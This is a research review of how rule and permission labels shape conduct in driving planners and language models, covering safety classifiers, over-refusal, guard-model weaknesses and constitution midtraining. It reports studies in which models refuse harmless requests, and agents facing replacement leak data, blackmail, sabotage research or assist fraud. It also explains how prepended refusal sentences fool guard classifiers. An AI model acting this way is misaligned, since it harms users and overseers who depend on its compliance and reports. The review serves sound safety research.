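Compliance with traffic lights held up best, even though the DriveSTA planners in this test were not trained on a score for it. A red light stays red when the car is moved sideways, whereas the steering needed to stay on the road changes.

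Rao and colleagues trained each version once and reported its best result on the test itself, so small differences are unreliable. None of these planners has a counterpart trained the same way but without rule scores, so the table can't show how much those scores helped in unfamiliar positions.

### When the test uses the training rules

The program that labels the training paths is almost the same as the one that scores the test. *NAVSIM* took its scoring formula from PDM, a rule-based planner that uses the formula to choose paths. Hydra-MDP is trained to predict the parts of that formula and combines its predictions in much the same way. A planner trained like this has an obvious advantage on the test over one trained only on human driving.

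A higher overall score can also reflect driving that few people would call better. DriveSTA-Scale scores 95.6 on the original benchmark, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. It scored 99.3 for avoiding collisions, 99.1 for staying on drivable ground and 97.4 for time to collision, while the humans had perfect scores on all three. Its overall score was higher because it scored 93.4 for progress and the humans scored 87.5. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed formula cannot capture every risk, and Rao and colleagues say that what counts as a valid path in their training depends on the simulator.

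Using the same rules for training and testing matters less if the question is only whether permission labels make a planner follow a rule. Chess researchers also test models on the rules that produced their training data. The driving scenes in the test are new, and the planner must judge them from its sensors, without the exact positions the simulator used. So leaving the drivable area less often is evidence that the planner follows that rule more reliably, even if the overall score is a doubtful measure of safety.

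The written rules can also be stricter than the norms they stand for. Drivers sometimes briefly enter the opposite lane to get around an obstacle, which violates the direction rule. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues ignore a violation in their test if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. Training labels without such an exception could teach a planner to wait behind the obstacle, a form of over-refusal.

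Tests with other rules would help settle this question. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues found that their score predicted 83 planners' results in a longer, interactive simulation fairly well. Its R² was 0.8, compared with 0.7 for a version without the rendered scenes. But they had to leave out traffic lights and lane keeping, and the correlation could weaken for planners trained to maximise the score.

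In *WPT*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained planners with scores modelled on NAVSIM's. They tested the planners on Bench2Drive, a separate simulator in which a drive succeeds only if the car arrives on time without a traffic violation. The success rate rose from 34.1% for their baseline to 54.5% for their best planner. Their method also used a learned model of how traffic will develop, so the rule scores may explain only part of the gain.

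### Choosing a path without the predicted scores

Hydra-MDP uses its predicted scores to choose a path, so they act as a soft version of the learned masks in games. The improvement may therefore come from this filter, and the imitation output may follow rules no better than before. The results with different weights support this explanation, since 4.4 points of the 6.9-point gain on drivable ground came from changing the weights used when choosing a path. Li, Li and colleagues found a similar result, with a rise from 92.0 to 96.0.

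Rao and colleagues' results also suggest that the filter matters. When their planner's path generator learned only from human paths, the best of its 64 candidates still scored 99.3 on average, but the one the planner selected scored 93.9. A compliant path was nearly always available, so most of the remaining failures came from selecting the wrong candidate.

To separate the two effects, researchers could train Hydra-MDP with all its score outputs, then set every weight except w₁ to zero so that the planner chooses by imitation score alone. If it still left the road less often than a planner trained only by imitation, then learning to predict the rule scores would have improved the shared features. Neither Hydra-MDP paper reports this test.

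Shang and colleagues removed the filter in a different way, by training the rule scores into the policy itself. Their policy is a softmax over 8,192 candidate paths, and its training target for each path is proportional to

similarity^0.1 × simulator score

where similarity measures closeness to the human's path. Halving the similarity therefore costs a path only as much as a 7% lower simulator score, while a path that leaves the road has a target of essentially zero. After training, the planner simply takes its most probable path. The table compares this with other kinds of training, before a further stage of fine-tuning.

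| Training | No at-fault collision | Drivable ground | Time to collision | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human paths only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 77.5 |
| Simulator scores only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 |
| Both, with separate score outputs | 97.8 | 96.0 | 93.7 | 81.6 |
| Both, in the policy | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 |

When the simulator scores were added to its training target, the policy left drivable ground in 2.7% of scenes, down from 8.8%, with no filter on the actions it chose. This is good evidence that such labels can change what a policy does. The planner trained on simulator scores alone had more collisions than the one trained on human paths, even though its labels covered collisions. Shang and colleagues attribute this to aggressive driving, so the human examples evidently still helped safety.

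*TerraTransfer++* (2026) also describes a planner that outputs a single path and learned from a teacher that picked the best of 16 paths. The planner scored 59.4 on the benchmark with rendered scenes, compared with 57.1 for the best earlier planner that used sensor data. Evidently, a planner can learn to do without a filter in unfamiliar positions too. But the score combines rule compliance with progress and comfort.

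Both of these methods apply the training signal directly to the policy's output, so they can't show whether predicting rule scores as a separate task improves the policy through shared features. Jiang and colleagues came closer to testing this by using predicted scores only during training. Their imitation score rated how closely a path matched the human's, and their rule scores followed NAVSIM's five measures. They tested the planner on nuScenes, another collection of recorded drives.

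| Scores in training | Scores used to choose a path | Collision rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 0.71% |
| Imitation | No | 0.23% |
| Imitation | Yes | 0.22% |
| Imitation and rules | No | 0.14% |
| Imitation and rules | Yes | 0.11% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that most of the benefit remained when the planner did not use the scores at test time. However, most of the benefit also came from the imitation score, which contains no rules. Training with the rule scores lowered the collision rate by a further 0.09 percentage points, and having the planner use them to choose lowered it by 0.03.

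Even that small effect may have little to do with the content of the rules. When Jiang and colleagues left out the collision score, the collision rate with scores in use rose from 0.11% to 0.22%, but leaving out the comfort score raised it to 0.23%. Comfort labels should not matter more than collision labels for avoiding collisions, so part of the difference is probably chance. In a smaller planner that never used scores at test time, adding the rule scores to training lowered the collision rate only from 0.25% to 0.24%.

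Simulated control tasks outside driving give clearer evidence of an effect through shared features. In *Traj-LeWM* (2026), an agent learned to tell better paths from worse ones, then chose its actions without using those judgements. Its average success rate was 89.0%, compared with 85.8% for an agent without the extra training. The rate rose to 93.5% when the agent also used the judgements to choose its actions. These figures measure task success, so they do not show whether better features would also have reduced violations.

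## Language models with a built-in safe-or-unsafe classifier

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse harmful requests by training it to reproduce examples in which harmful requests get refusals and ordinary requests get helpful answers. This is a form of behaviour cloning. Many also use reinforcement learning to reward the replies people prefer. Both methods teach the model what to write without requiring it to state whether a request is allowed.

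A refusal implicitly labels a request as not permitted, as when a reply opens with "Sorry". But the model learns this label along with much about tone and phrasing. Some researchers therefore train the model to give a separate verdict, safe or unsafe, and connect that verdict to its replies. People or other models supply the labels.

### A single bit between verdict and reply

*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) built a verdict of this kind into Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model that can already follow instructions. A module inserted halfway through the network computes a logit from the lower layers' features for the prompt. The "safety bit" is 1 (safe) if the logit is above zero and 0 (unsafe) otherwise. The upper layers receive the bit as an extra input while they generate the reply.

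The researchers first trained only the classifier, leaving the original model unchanged. They used 18,000 safe prompts from a collection of everyday instructions and 18,000 unsafe ones from a collection built for safety research. On new prompts from the same two collections, the classifier made almost no mistakes. Its average logit was about 17 for safe prompts and −14 for unsafe ones, both far from the threshold.

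They then taught the upper layers to act on the bit, using 9,000 ordinary prompts. Each prompt appeared once with a helpful answer and the bit set to 1, and once with a stock refusal and the bit set to 0. For example, the model learned to explain the benefits of data visualisation tools when the bit was 1 and to refuse when it was 0. Because the prompts were identical, a model that did not use the bit could at best give each kind of reply a probability of one half. An ordinary auxiliary loss does not train the policy to use what the classifier has learned.

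### The question about killing a Python process

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues tested the model on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, often because of an alarming word. The table also includes results for the original model and a version fine-tuned only on the helpful answers.

| Model | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
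| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Fine-tuned on helpful answers | 84.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier sets the bit | 32.8% | 99.5% |
| Researchers set the bit to "safe" | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Researchers set the bit to "unsafe" | 0% | 100% |

With the classifier in control, the model refused 115 more unsafe prompts than the original did, but it also stopped answering 155 safe ones. One of these was "How can I kill a Python process?", a routine question about stopping a program. The classifier evidently reacted to the word "kill".

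The last two rows show that the model's replies followed the bit almost perfectly. When the researchers set the bit to "unsafe", the model refused everything, and when they set it to "safe", it behaved much like the original. The fault was therefore in the classifier's verdicts on harmless prompts that looked harmful. At most 4.8% of these prompts can have gone unanswered for any other reason, so the classifier must have wrongly marked 62–67% of them as unsafe.

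The classifier's near-perfect score on its own test prompts did not reveal this problem. Its safe and unsafe training prompts came from different collections, so it could separate them by topic and vocabulary without learning what makes a request harmful. XSTest is an out-of-distribution test because alarming words in its prompts don't reliably indicate harm. Feng, Gambardella and colleagues also attribute the problem to narrow training data and expect more varied prompts to help.

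On three collections of harmful questions, some of which used jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's refusals), the overall attack success rate fell from 24.1% for the original model to about 2.2%. This is a large drop, but the modified model also answered fewer safe prompts.

The module also lowered the model's score on a test of school mathematics from 36.1% to 24.0%. The version fine-tuned on the same helpful answers without the module scored 33.6%, so the choice of answers explains only a small part of the drop.

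The experiment also lacks the most important comparison for this question, a model trained in the ordinary way to refuse the 18,000 unsafe prompts. The fine-tuned version never saw those prompts or any refusals, so we can't tell how much of the improvement on unsafe requests came from making the verdict explicit and how much came from the additional safety data.

### A classifier trained together with the replies

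Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, argue that ordinary refusal training relies on the model learning implicitly to classify requests as safe or unsafe, and that competing goals such as style dilute what it learns. Their method adds a special token to the start of the input and trains the model to classify the request as benign or malicious at that token. They gave the loss for this classification a weight of 0.1 or less so that it would not damage the model's writing. Their 29,600 fine-tuning examples were half benign and half malicious, with refusals as the replies to the malicious ones. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, they added an earlier round of training on Wikipedia text that another model had labelled as benign or harmful.

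The verdict affects the reply in two ways. First, the model can use the features at the special token as it writes, much as it uses the words of the request. Second, if the classifier marks the request as malicious, the software inserts the opening words of a refusal and the model continues from there. The classifier checks again as the reply grows, and several malicious verdicts in a row trigger the same insertion.

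In an appendix, Li and Kim report removing the special token after training, which removed the classifier and both ways it could affect the reply. The driving studies lacked this kind of test. The table gives the share of plainly worded harmful requests that got a harmful answer, on two standard sets of requests.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | AdvBench (520 requests) | HEx-PHI (330 requests) |
| --- | --- | --- |
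| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples | 1.15% | 3.33% |
| Trained with the classifier, classifier in use | 0.19% | 0.3% |
| Trained with the classifier, classifier removed | 1.15% | 3.03% |

Across the 850 requests, harmful answers fell from about 17 to 2 with the classifier in use. There were about 16 with the classifier turned off. Li and Kim find this reassuring because the model falls back to its usual level of safety. The result also means that learning to classify requests did not measurably improve the model's own replies through the features the two tasks share.

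The result doesn't rule out such an effect. Ordinary fine-tuning had left only 17 failures, so there was little to improve. Li and Kim had also deliberately kept the two tasks apart, with a small λ and limits on which tokens could use the classifier's features. Jailbreaks would have been a more sensitive test, because some worked more than 90% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. With the classifier in use, none in the main comparison worked more than 2% of the time, but Li and Kim did not repeat those attacks with the classifier removed.

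They also did not measure over-refusal, although they warn that stricter settings could cause it. Their only measure of safety was attack success. Another model, Mistral 7B, kept nearly all of its general ability with a version of the method, but the tests covered mathematics and general knowledge. Such tests contain few questions that sound dangerous, so they are unlikely to detect over-refusal. The benign training examples were again ordinary instructions, so this classifier may well share Safe Transformer's problem with the word "kill".

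### Harmfulness and refusal inside the network

Researchers have also looked for a mismatch between how a model judges a request and how it responds in models without an added classifier. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn.

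They examined cases in which the model accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. When it accepted a harmful instruction, the activations at the first point resembled those for other harmful instructions, while those at the second resembled those for instructions the model accepted. When it refused a harmless instruction, the activations resembled those for harmless instructions at the first point and those for refused instructions at the second. In many of these cases, the model had therefore distinguished harmful from harmless instructions before giving the wrong kind of reply.

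Zhao and colleagues changed the activations to test what each pattern does, since similarity alone can't establish this. They subtracted the average activations for harmless instructions from those for harmful ones to get a "harmfulness direction", and obtained a "refusal direction" at the later point. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless instruction made the model refuse it. To distinguish their effects, they appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction therefore made the model refuse, generally without changing its assessment of whether the request was harmful.

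These results give some support to the idea that better judgement leads to better conduct, because changing the harmfulness features led to refusals. But some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact, and when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models' internal representation of harmfulness hardly changed. Training that improves only judgement may therefore not improve conduct.

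*HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties a model's harmfulness and refusal directions together, in both the prompt and the reply. It reports a better balance of robustness, capability and usability than six other safety methods, without more over-refusal. Safe Transformer shows the limit of this approach, since a model that always acts on its safety verdict will wrongly refuse or comply whenever the verdict is wrong.

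The model's internal classification of a request as safe or unsafe can also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe it as more robust than the decision to refuse, but Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that it depends on how explicitly the request is worded, as do the outputs of separate safety classifiers. The internal classification and the refusal can therefore fail on the same requests.

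### Classifiers that mistake refusal wording for safety

Many companies run a separate classifier, called a guard model, alongside a chatbot to check its replies. A guard model learns from labelled examples, as a built-in classifier does, and it can learn the wrong pattern from them.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined a widely used training set called WildGuardMix. It contains 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". Those labels may all be right, but the data contains no reply that apologises and then gives harmful information. A classifier trained on this data can therefore fit the examples by treating refusal wording as proof that a reply is safe.

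To test for this shortcut, the researchers added a sentence to the beginning of replies that people had labelled harmful, leaving the harmful content unchanged. For 37.7% of the replies, at least one of three refusal sentences changed the verdict of WildGuard-7B, a guard trained on that data, from harmful to unharmful. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, did so for only 0.7%. The guard had classified only 67.4% of the replies as harmful before any sentence was added, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct detections.

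More complete refusals changed more verdicts. The words "I cannot" changed 4.6% of verdicts, a full refusal sentence changed 21.4%, and the same sentence with an apology changed 37.7%. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe replies, such as explanations of the danger or offers of other help, changed their verdicts only about 5% of the time, close to their rates for the control sentences. These guards differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that the range of training examples matters as much as the accuracy of the labels.

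Feng, Zang and colleagues also weakened the shortcut without retraining. In seven guards, they suppressed a small set of components that contributed to it, and the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before, which suggests that the shortcut is partly separate from that ability.

The shortcut could also affect Li and Kim's results. Their software inserts refusal wording into replies, and they first used Llama Guard 3 to check whether replies were harmful. Feng, Zang and colleagues found the same weakness in the Llama Guard family. GPT-4 then reviewed only the replies that Llama Guard 3 had flagged. Li and Kim found that this procedure agreed completely with GPT-4 alone on their test data, so any effect on their figures is probably small.

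### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Ordinary refusal training can also produce over-refusal, with no classifier involved. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, traced this to the way one training example affects the model's reply to another. Training on a prompt x changes the logits for a different prompt x′ roughly in proportion to

K(x′,x) = ∇z(x′)·∇z(x)ᵀ

where ∇z(x) describes how the logits for x respond to each of the network's parameters. If the same parameters affect both prompts in the same way, teaching the model to refuse one also makes it more likely to refuse the other.

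In the simplest case, training changes only the weights of the output layer, and K depends on the overlap between the features of the two prompts. Suppose one feature stands for the word "kill" and another for whether someone would get hurt. A request for help with a murder is (1, 1) and the question about the Python process is (1, 0). If a training step adds 0.1 times the first prompt's features to the weights for refusing, the refusal logit rises by 0.2 for the murder request and by 0.1 for the Python question. If the network instead represented the Python question as (1, −1), the contributions of the two features would cancel out and its refusal logit would not change. Overlapping features also made the Craftax agents less likely to descend a staircase they had never seen.

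Lu, Xu and colleagues measured K during refusal training and found that it stayed high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resembled them. Ordinary training did not separate the two groups, so refusals of both rose together.

They therefore added an earlier stage of training, using 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless look-alikes from XSTest. The loss pushed the features of the two groups apart in a middle layer, while the later layers stayed fixed. Ordinary refusal training followed. The labels in the first stage are in effect permission labels, although the model never outputs a verdict. For comparison, they trained another version that included the harmless look-alikes in its ordinary fine-tuning data. The table gives the share of harmless look-alikes answered in XSTest and the larger OR-Bench, and the share of replies to harmful prompts that a guard model judged safe.

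| Model | Training | XSTest | OR-Bench | Safe replies to harmful prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal training only | 66% | 34% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Look-alikes in the fine-tuning data | 74% | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Features separated first | 93% | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal training only | 79% | 59% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B | Look-alikes in the fine-tuning data | 84% | 59% | 91% |
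| Llama-3-8B | Features separated first | 93% | 85% | 91% |

The XSTest results are weak evidence because the same prompts appeared in training. On OR-Bench, a better test, the share of harmless prompts answered rose by 37 percentage points for Qwen and 26 for Llama, while safety fell by only one or two points. Putting the same look-alike prompts into the fine-tuning data helped much less, so the gain depended on how training used them.

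In this experiment, permission labels improved a model's replies through shared features alone, which Li and Kim's test without the classifier did not show. Two differences may explain this. The labels targeted the cases that the model confused, and they shaped its features before it learned to refuse, so refusals were less likely to spread to safe prompts through overlapping features. The labels reduced over-refusal, but neither model in the table became better at handling harmful prompts. The researchers also did not test a first stage that separated two unrelated groups of prompts, which would have shown how much the content of the labels mattered.

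The separation also made replies to ordinary instructions slightly worse, as judged by another language model. It chose replies from the Qwen version with separated features 46% of the time and those from the version with only refusal training 54% of the time.

### Refusals with and without reasons

The wording of refusals in the training data also affects what a model learns. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split typical refusals into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that follow it. They then fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and the same 256 harmful requests, varying which parts of the replies to the harmful requests each copy was trained on. The last column gives results for two sets of harmful requests.

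| Reply to harmful requests in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 39% | 2%, 2% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 3%, 2% |
| Reasons, then stock sentence | 60% | 2%, 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2%, 6% |
| Reasons only, in general terms | 66% | 3%, 2% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 80% | 4%, 5% |

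The model trained on the stock sentence followed by reasons declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained only on reasons gave instructions. Kim and Kim argue that because the stock sentence is the same for every harmful request, the model learns to connect it with surface features those requests share, such as the phrase "blow up". Reasons vary with the request, so to predict them the model has to consider what the user wants to do. The position of the stock sentence fits this explanation, because a model that has to write the reasons first can't begin with a verdict based on a single word.

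Replies that named the requested act also raised the share of harmful requests answered, from 2% to 4–5%. On a broader set of jailbreak tests, the overall attack success rate was about the same with reasons only (20%) as with the stock sentence and reasons together (21%). Mistral 7B also answered more of the harmless prompts with reasons that named the act (83%) than with the stock sentence and reasons (49%).

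A safety bit and a stock sentence mark a request as forbidden without giving a reason. Adding reasons gives the model part of the rule, but only as it applies to one request at a time, whereas training on written rules gives it the rule in general terms.

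## Language models trained on the text of their rules

AI companies write documents describing how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Developers usually train models on example replies that comply with such a document, but the same examples may fit several different rules. Some researchers therefore also train models on text that states the rules and gives the reasons for them. The model learns to predict the content of the rules, without classifying each request as safe or unsafe.

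### The same cheese preferences with different reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining on a huge collection of text and fine-tuning on demonstrations. In this midtraining stage, the model learns to predict synthetic documents that discuss its rules and the reasons behind them.

The first experiment used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Both trained on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but the first copy's documents gave affordability as the reason and the second's gave pro-American values. Both then trained on identical chats that expressed the preferences. Afterwards, the first copy tended to choose cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Copies that trained on the documents but not the chats showed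 these values less strongly.

The chats were identical, so the difference between the two models must come from the documents. But the documents might have changed the models' values directly, whatever the chats contained. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked this on six models by calculating

T(documents and chats) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

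where T is how often a model expresses the value in question. Suppose T is 50% with neither, 55% with only the chats and 60% with only the documents. If the two effects simply add up, T is 65% with both and the result is zero. If T is 80% with both, the result is 15 points, which means that the documents changed what the model learned from the chats.

Of the twelve results (six models, two values each), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could not be distinguished from zero. The Llama model's results were 16 points for pro-American values and −4 for affordability. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to recreate some of the original data, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the effect seems to vary widely between models.

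### An email agent that faces replacement

The cheese experiment is weak evidence about compliance, because preferring an expensive painting breaks no rule. In a second experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues measured harmful conduct directly. The model works as a company's email agent and is given messages indicating that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. The demonstrations were short conversations with a single reply and no tools, so the test was well outside the training distribution.

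The midtraining documents discussed a set of principles written for this purpose. The principles explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a good end may not justify harmful means, and they drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

For comparison, the researchers trained other copies only on demonstrations with written reasoning. They based this training on deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the method as teaching a model to identify the relevant safety policies and reason about them before it replies. The comparison used only the method's supervised fine-tuning stage, so it did not test the whole method.

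The table gives the share of test runs with harmful conduct. Baines and colleagues later measured the released models again.

| Model | Measured by | Before this training | Demonstrations with reasoning | Midtraining, then demonstrations with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Li, Wichers and colleagues | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Baines and colleagues | 67% | 48% | 3% |
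| Qwen3-32B | Li, Wichers and colleagues | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Baines and colleagues | 51% | 14% | 11% |

The difference between the last two columns is the effect of adding the documents, which is very large for Qwen2.5-32B. For Qwen3-32B, the demonstrations had already removed most of the harmful conduct, and in the second set of measurements the documents reduced it by only another 3 points. Li, Wichers and colleagues write that neither midtraining nor demonstrations alone came close to the combination, which fits the Qwen2.5-32B results much better than the Qwen3-32B results.

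Midtraining followed by demonstrations without reasoning also did better on both models than demonstrations with reasoning. That could be useful to developers who avoid training on a model's written reasoning so that it stays reliable for monitoring.

The researchers then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, with the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to do equally well. Qwen3-32B needed about 10 times fewer with reasoning and 60 times fewer without. But when demonstrations with reasoning were plentiful, Qwen3-32B did about as well without midtraining, and both versions came close to zero harmful conduct. A harder test might still show a difference between them, since neither had much room to improve on this one.

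These figures don't measure over-refusal.

### Reasons and more detailed rules

Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote three versions of a document with the same five core rules to find out which kind works best. One stated the rules and what they required. Another added the reasons for each rule. The third divided each rule into many narrower rules, and was as long as the version with reasons. They used the same amount of training for each version.

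Both longer versions reduced harmful conduct more than the bare rules did. They also reduced what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons. On Qwen3-32B, it was 6%, 2% and 0%. More detail helped, but an explanation of the same length prevented more policy misuse. Training on reasons also did better in Kim and Kim's refusal experiment.

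### Advising others and behaving well

Anthropic has tested similar methods on its Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI had the chance to do something unethical and didn't. They then tested whether the model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in similar situations. The average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The AI behaved well in both sets of transcripts, so most of the improvement must have come from the reasoning.

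The researchers then tried training on conversations in which Claude advises a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by violating a norm or avoiding oversight. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1%. Reaching that rate had taken about 85 million tokens of the transcripts in which an AI itself faced the temptation.

This is unusually direct evidence that learning to judge what is permitted can improve what a model does, because Claude learned to assess other people's options and then behaved better when it had to act itself. The improvement depended on the quality of the judgements. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Training on the unrevised answers left misconduct at 19%, so practice at giving advice on difficult subjects was not enough.

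Dionisopoulos and colleagues' chess models got no such benefit from questions about the rules. One possible reason for the difference is that in the tests Claude wrote out and compared its options before acting, much as it did when giving advice.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This drop can't be attributed to the rules alone, because stories reduced misconduct even without the documents. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and they described the characters' thoughts as well as their actions.

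Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. However, the models had trained on different numbers of documents, which could have separately improved recall and reduced blackmail.

### Effects that last and effects that fade

Models usually go through reinforcement learning after training on documents. When Kutasov and colleagues gave a smaller Claude model reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. One model trained on 340 million tokens of stories, articles and other texts about AIs that made good choices, and another trained on similar texts about AIs that made bad ones. Both then learned mathematics, coding and general reasoning, with no safety training.

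The two models still differed on multiple-choice questions close to the texts. In more realistic tests of agents, neither differed much overall from a model that had not been trained on the texts. In chat tests, both models, including the one trained on accounts of misbehaving AIs, usually did at least as well as the model without that training. Their better scores may therefore have come from the subject of the texts rather than the conduct described in them. The texts did not teach a set of rules, so the experiment does not show whether the effects of training on rules would have lasted better.

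Evidence from released models is encouraging, but the cause of the improvement is unclear. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda broke Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then tested models in long conversations designed to make them break the rules. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers can't tell how much of this came from training on the documents, from better training in general, or from models recognising that they were being tested. Models that do well in one set of scenarios may also still misbehave in others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

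### Rules that appear only in documents

Baines and colleagues designed a simpler test of whether a model will follow a rule it has read about but never seen in its demonstrations. The model plays a clerk in a fictional port who assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter determines which crews qualify and which of them goes first, and it never mentions price. Suppose two crews qualify. One costs 100 coins and has had nine voyages this year, while the other costs 150 and has had four. Under the charter, the second crew gets the voyage because it has had fewer, but a profit-maximising clerk would choose the first.

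The charter documents covered all seven clauses that can decide an assignment, but the assignments in the demonstrations depended on only five. A control model was trained on the same demonstrations, but with unrelated documents instead of the charter documents. Both models learned to follow the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, so the charter documents added nothing for those clauses. The table shows how often each model followed the other two.

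| Model | Unrelated documents | Charter documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

The rule text helped, but the models still broke the undemonstrated rules in 47% and 63% of cases. Some documents contained worked examples of clerks applying these two clauses. When the researchers replaced those documents with general descriptions, the gain shrank in both models, so part of it had come from the worked examples.

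In another experiment, every demonstration was consistent with both following the charter and maximising profit. After training on 190 million tokens about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed it in 90% of test cases where the two conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. Those 164 were the only demonstrations that distinguished the two motives, so their large effect is less surprising. Even so, a developer who trains on many thousands of examples could easily include a few that contradict the rules.

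After this change, the model could still state the charter's clauses, and it claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before. Some models trained by reinforcement learning even quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew, so a model could know a rule, and even endorse it, without following it.

The email agent was more resistant to contradictory examples. When 2% of the demonstrations contradicted the principles, the midtrained Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful conduct rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without midtraining. At 20%, the midtrained model matched the original model's rate of 67%.

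Training on demonstrations can also make models less likely to follow the rules that the demonstrations leave out. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about Python 4, an invented programming language, and then on demonstrations of only four of its rules. In the largest model, use of those four rules rose from 76% to 91%, while use of four others fell from 75% to 50%. Most of these experiments used a single training run and an artificial task, and AI companies may have better methods than the published ones.

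### Learning a company's policy document

Business agents often work from long policy documents, such as an airline's rules on baggage fees. The document usually goes into the prompt and can take up tens of thousands of tokens. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to work without the document in the prompt, which needed only a short code identifying the policy.

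The researchers generated artificial policies with nested "if this, then that" conditions. Some models trained only on demonstrations of completed tasks. Others first trained on paraphrases of the policies, questions and answers about them, and simulated cases that required applying the rules. The table gives the share of tasks completed when the conditions were three levels deep.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
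| --- | --- | --- |
| None, with the policy in the prompt | 1% | 53% |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 0% | 1% |
| Policy material, then 1,000 demonstrations | 36% | 16% |
| 30,000 demonstrations | 52% | 36% |
| Policy material, then 30,000 demonstrations | 85% | 47% |

The policy material helped in every case, but Qwen3-32B still did best when it could read the document during the task. The first stage also included the demonstrations, so those models had extra practice at the tasks, which may explain part of the gain. Leaving out the simulated cases lowered Qwen3-32B's final result from 47% to 44%, so most of the improvement did not depend on them.

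Qwen3-32B also got worse at answering questions about the policy as it got better at the tasks. After training on the policy material and 1,000 demonstrations, it scored 59 out of 100 on these questions. With 30,000 demonstrations, it scored 13 and completed nearly three times as many tasks. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found a similar mismatch in chess.

A policy learned this way is hard to change through the prompt. When the prompt overrode some of the rules, the model with the most training completed 25% of tasks, while the untrained model, given the full policy in its prompt, completed 53%. When the prompt replaced the policy entirely, the trained model completed only 5%. This is a serious weakness if a company wants to withdraw a permission without retraining its agent.

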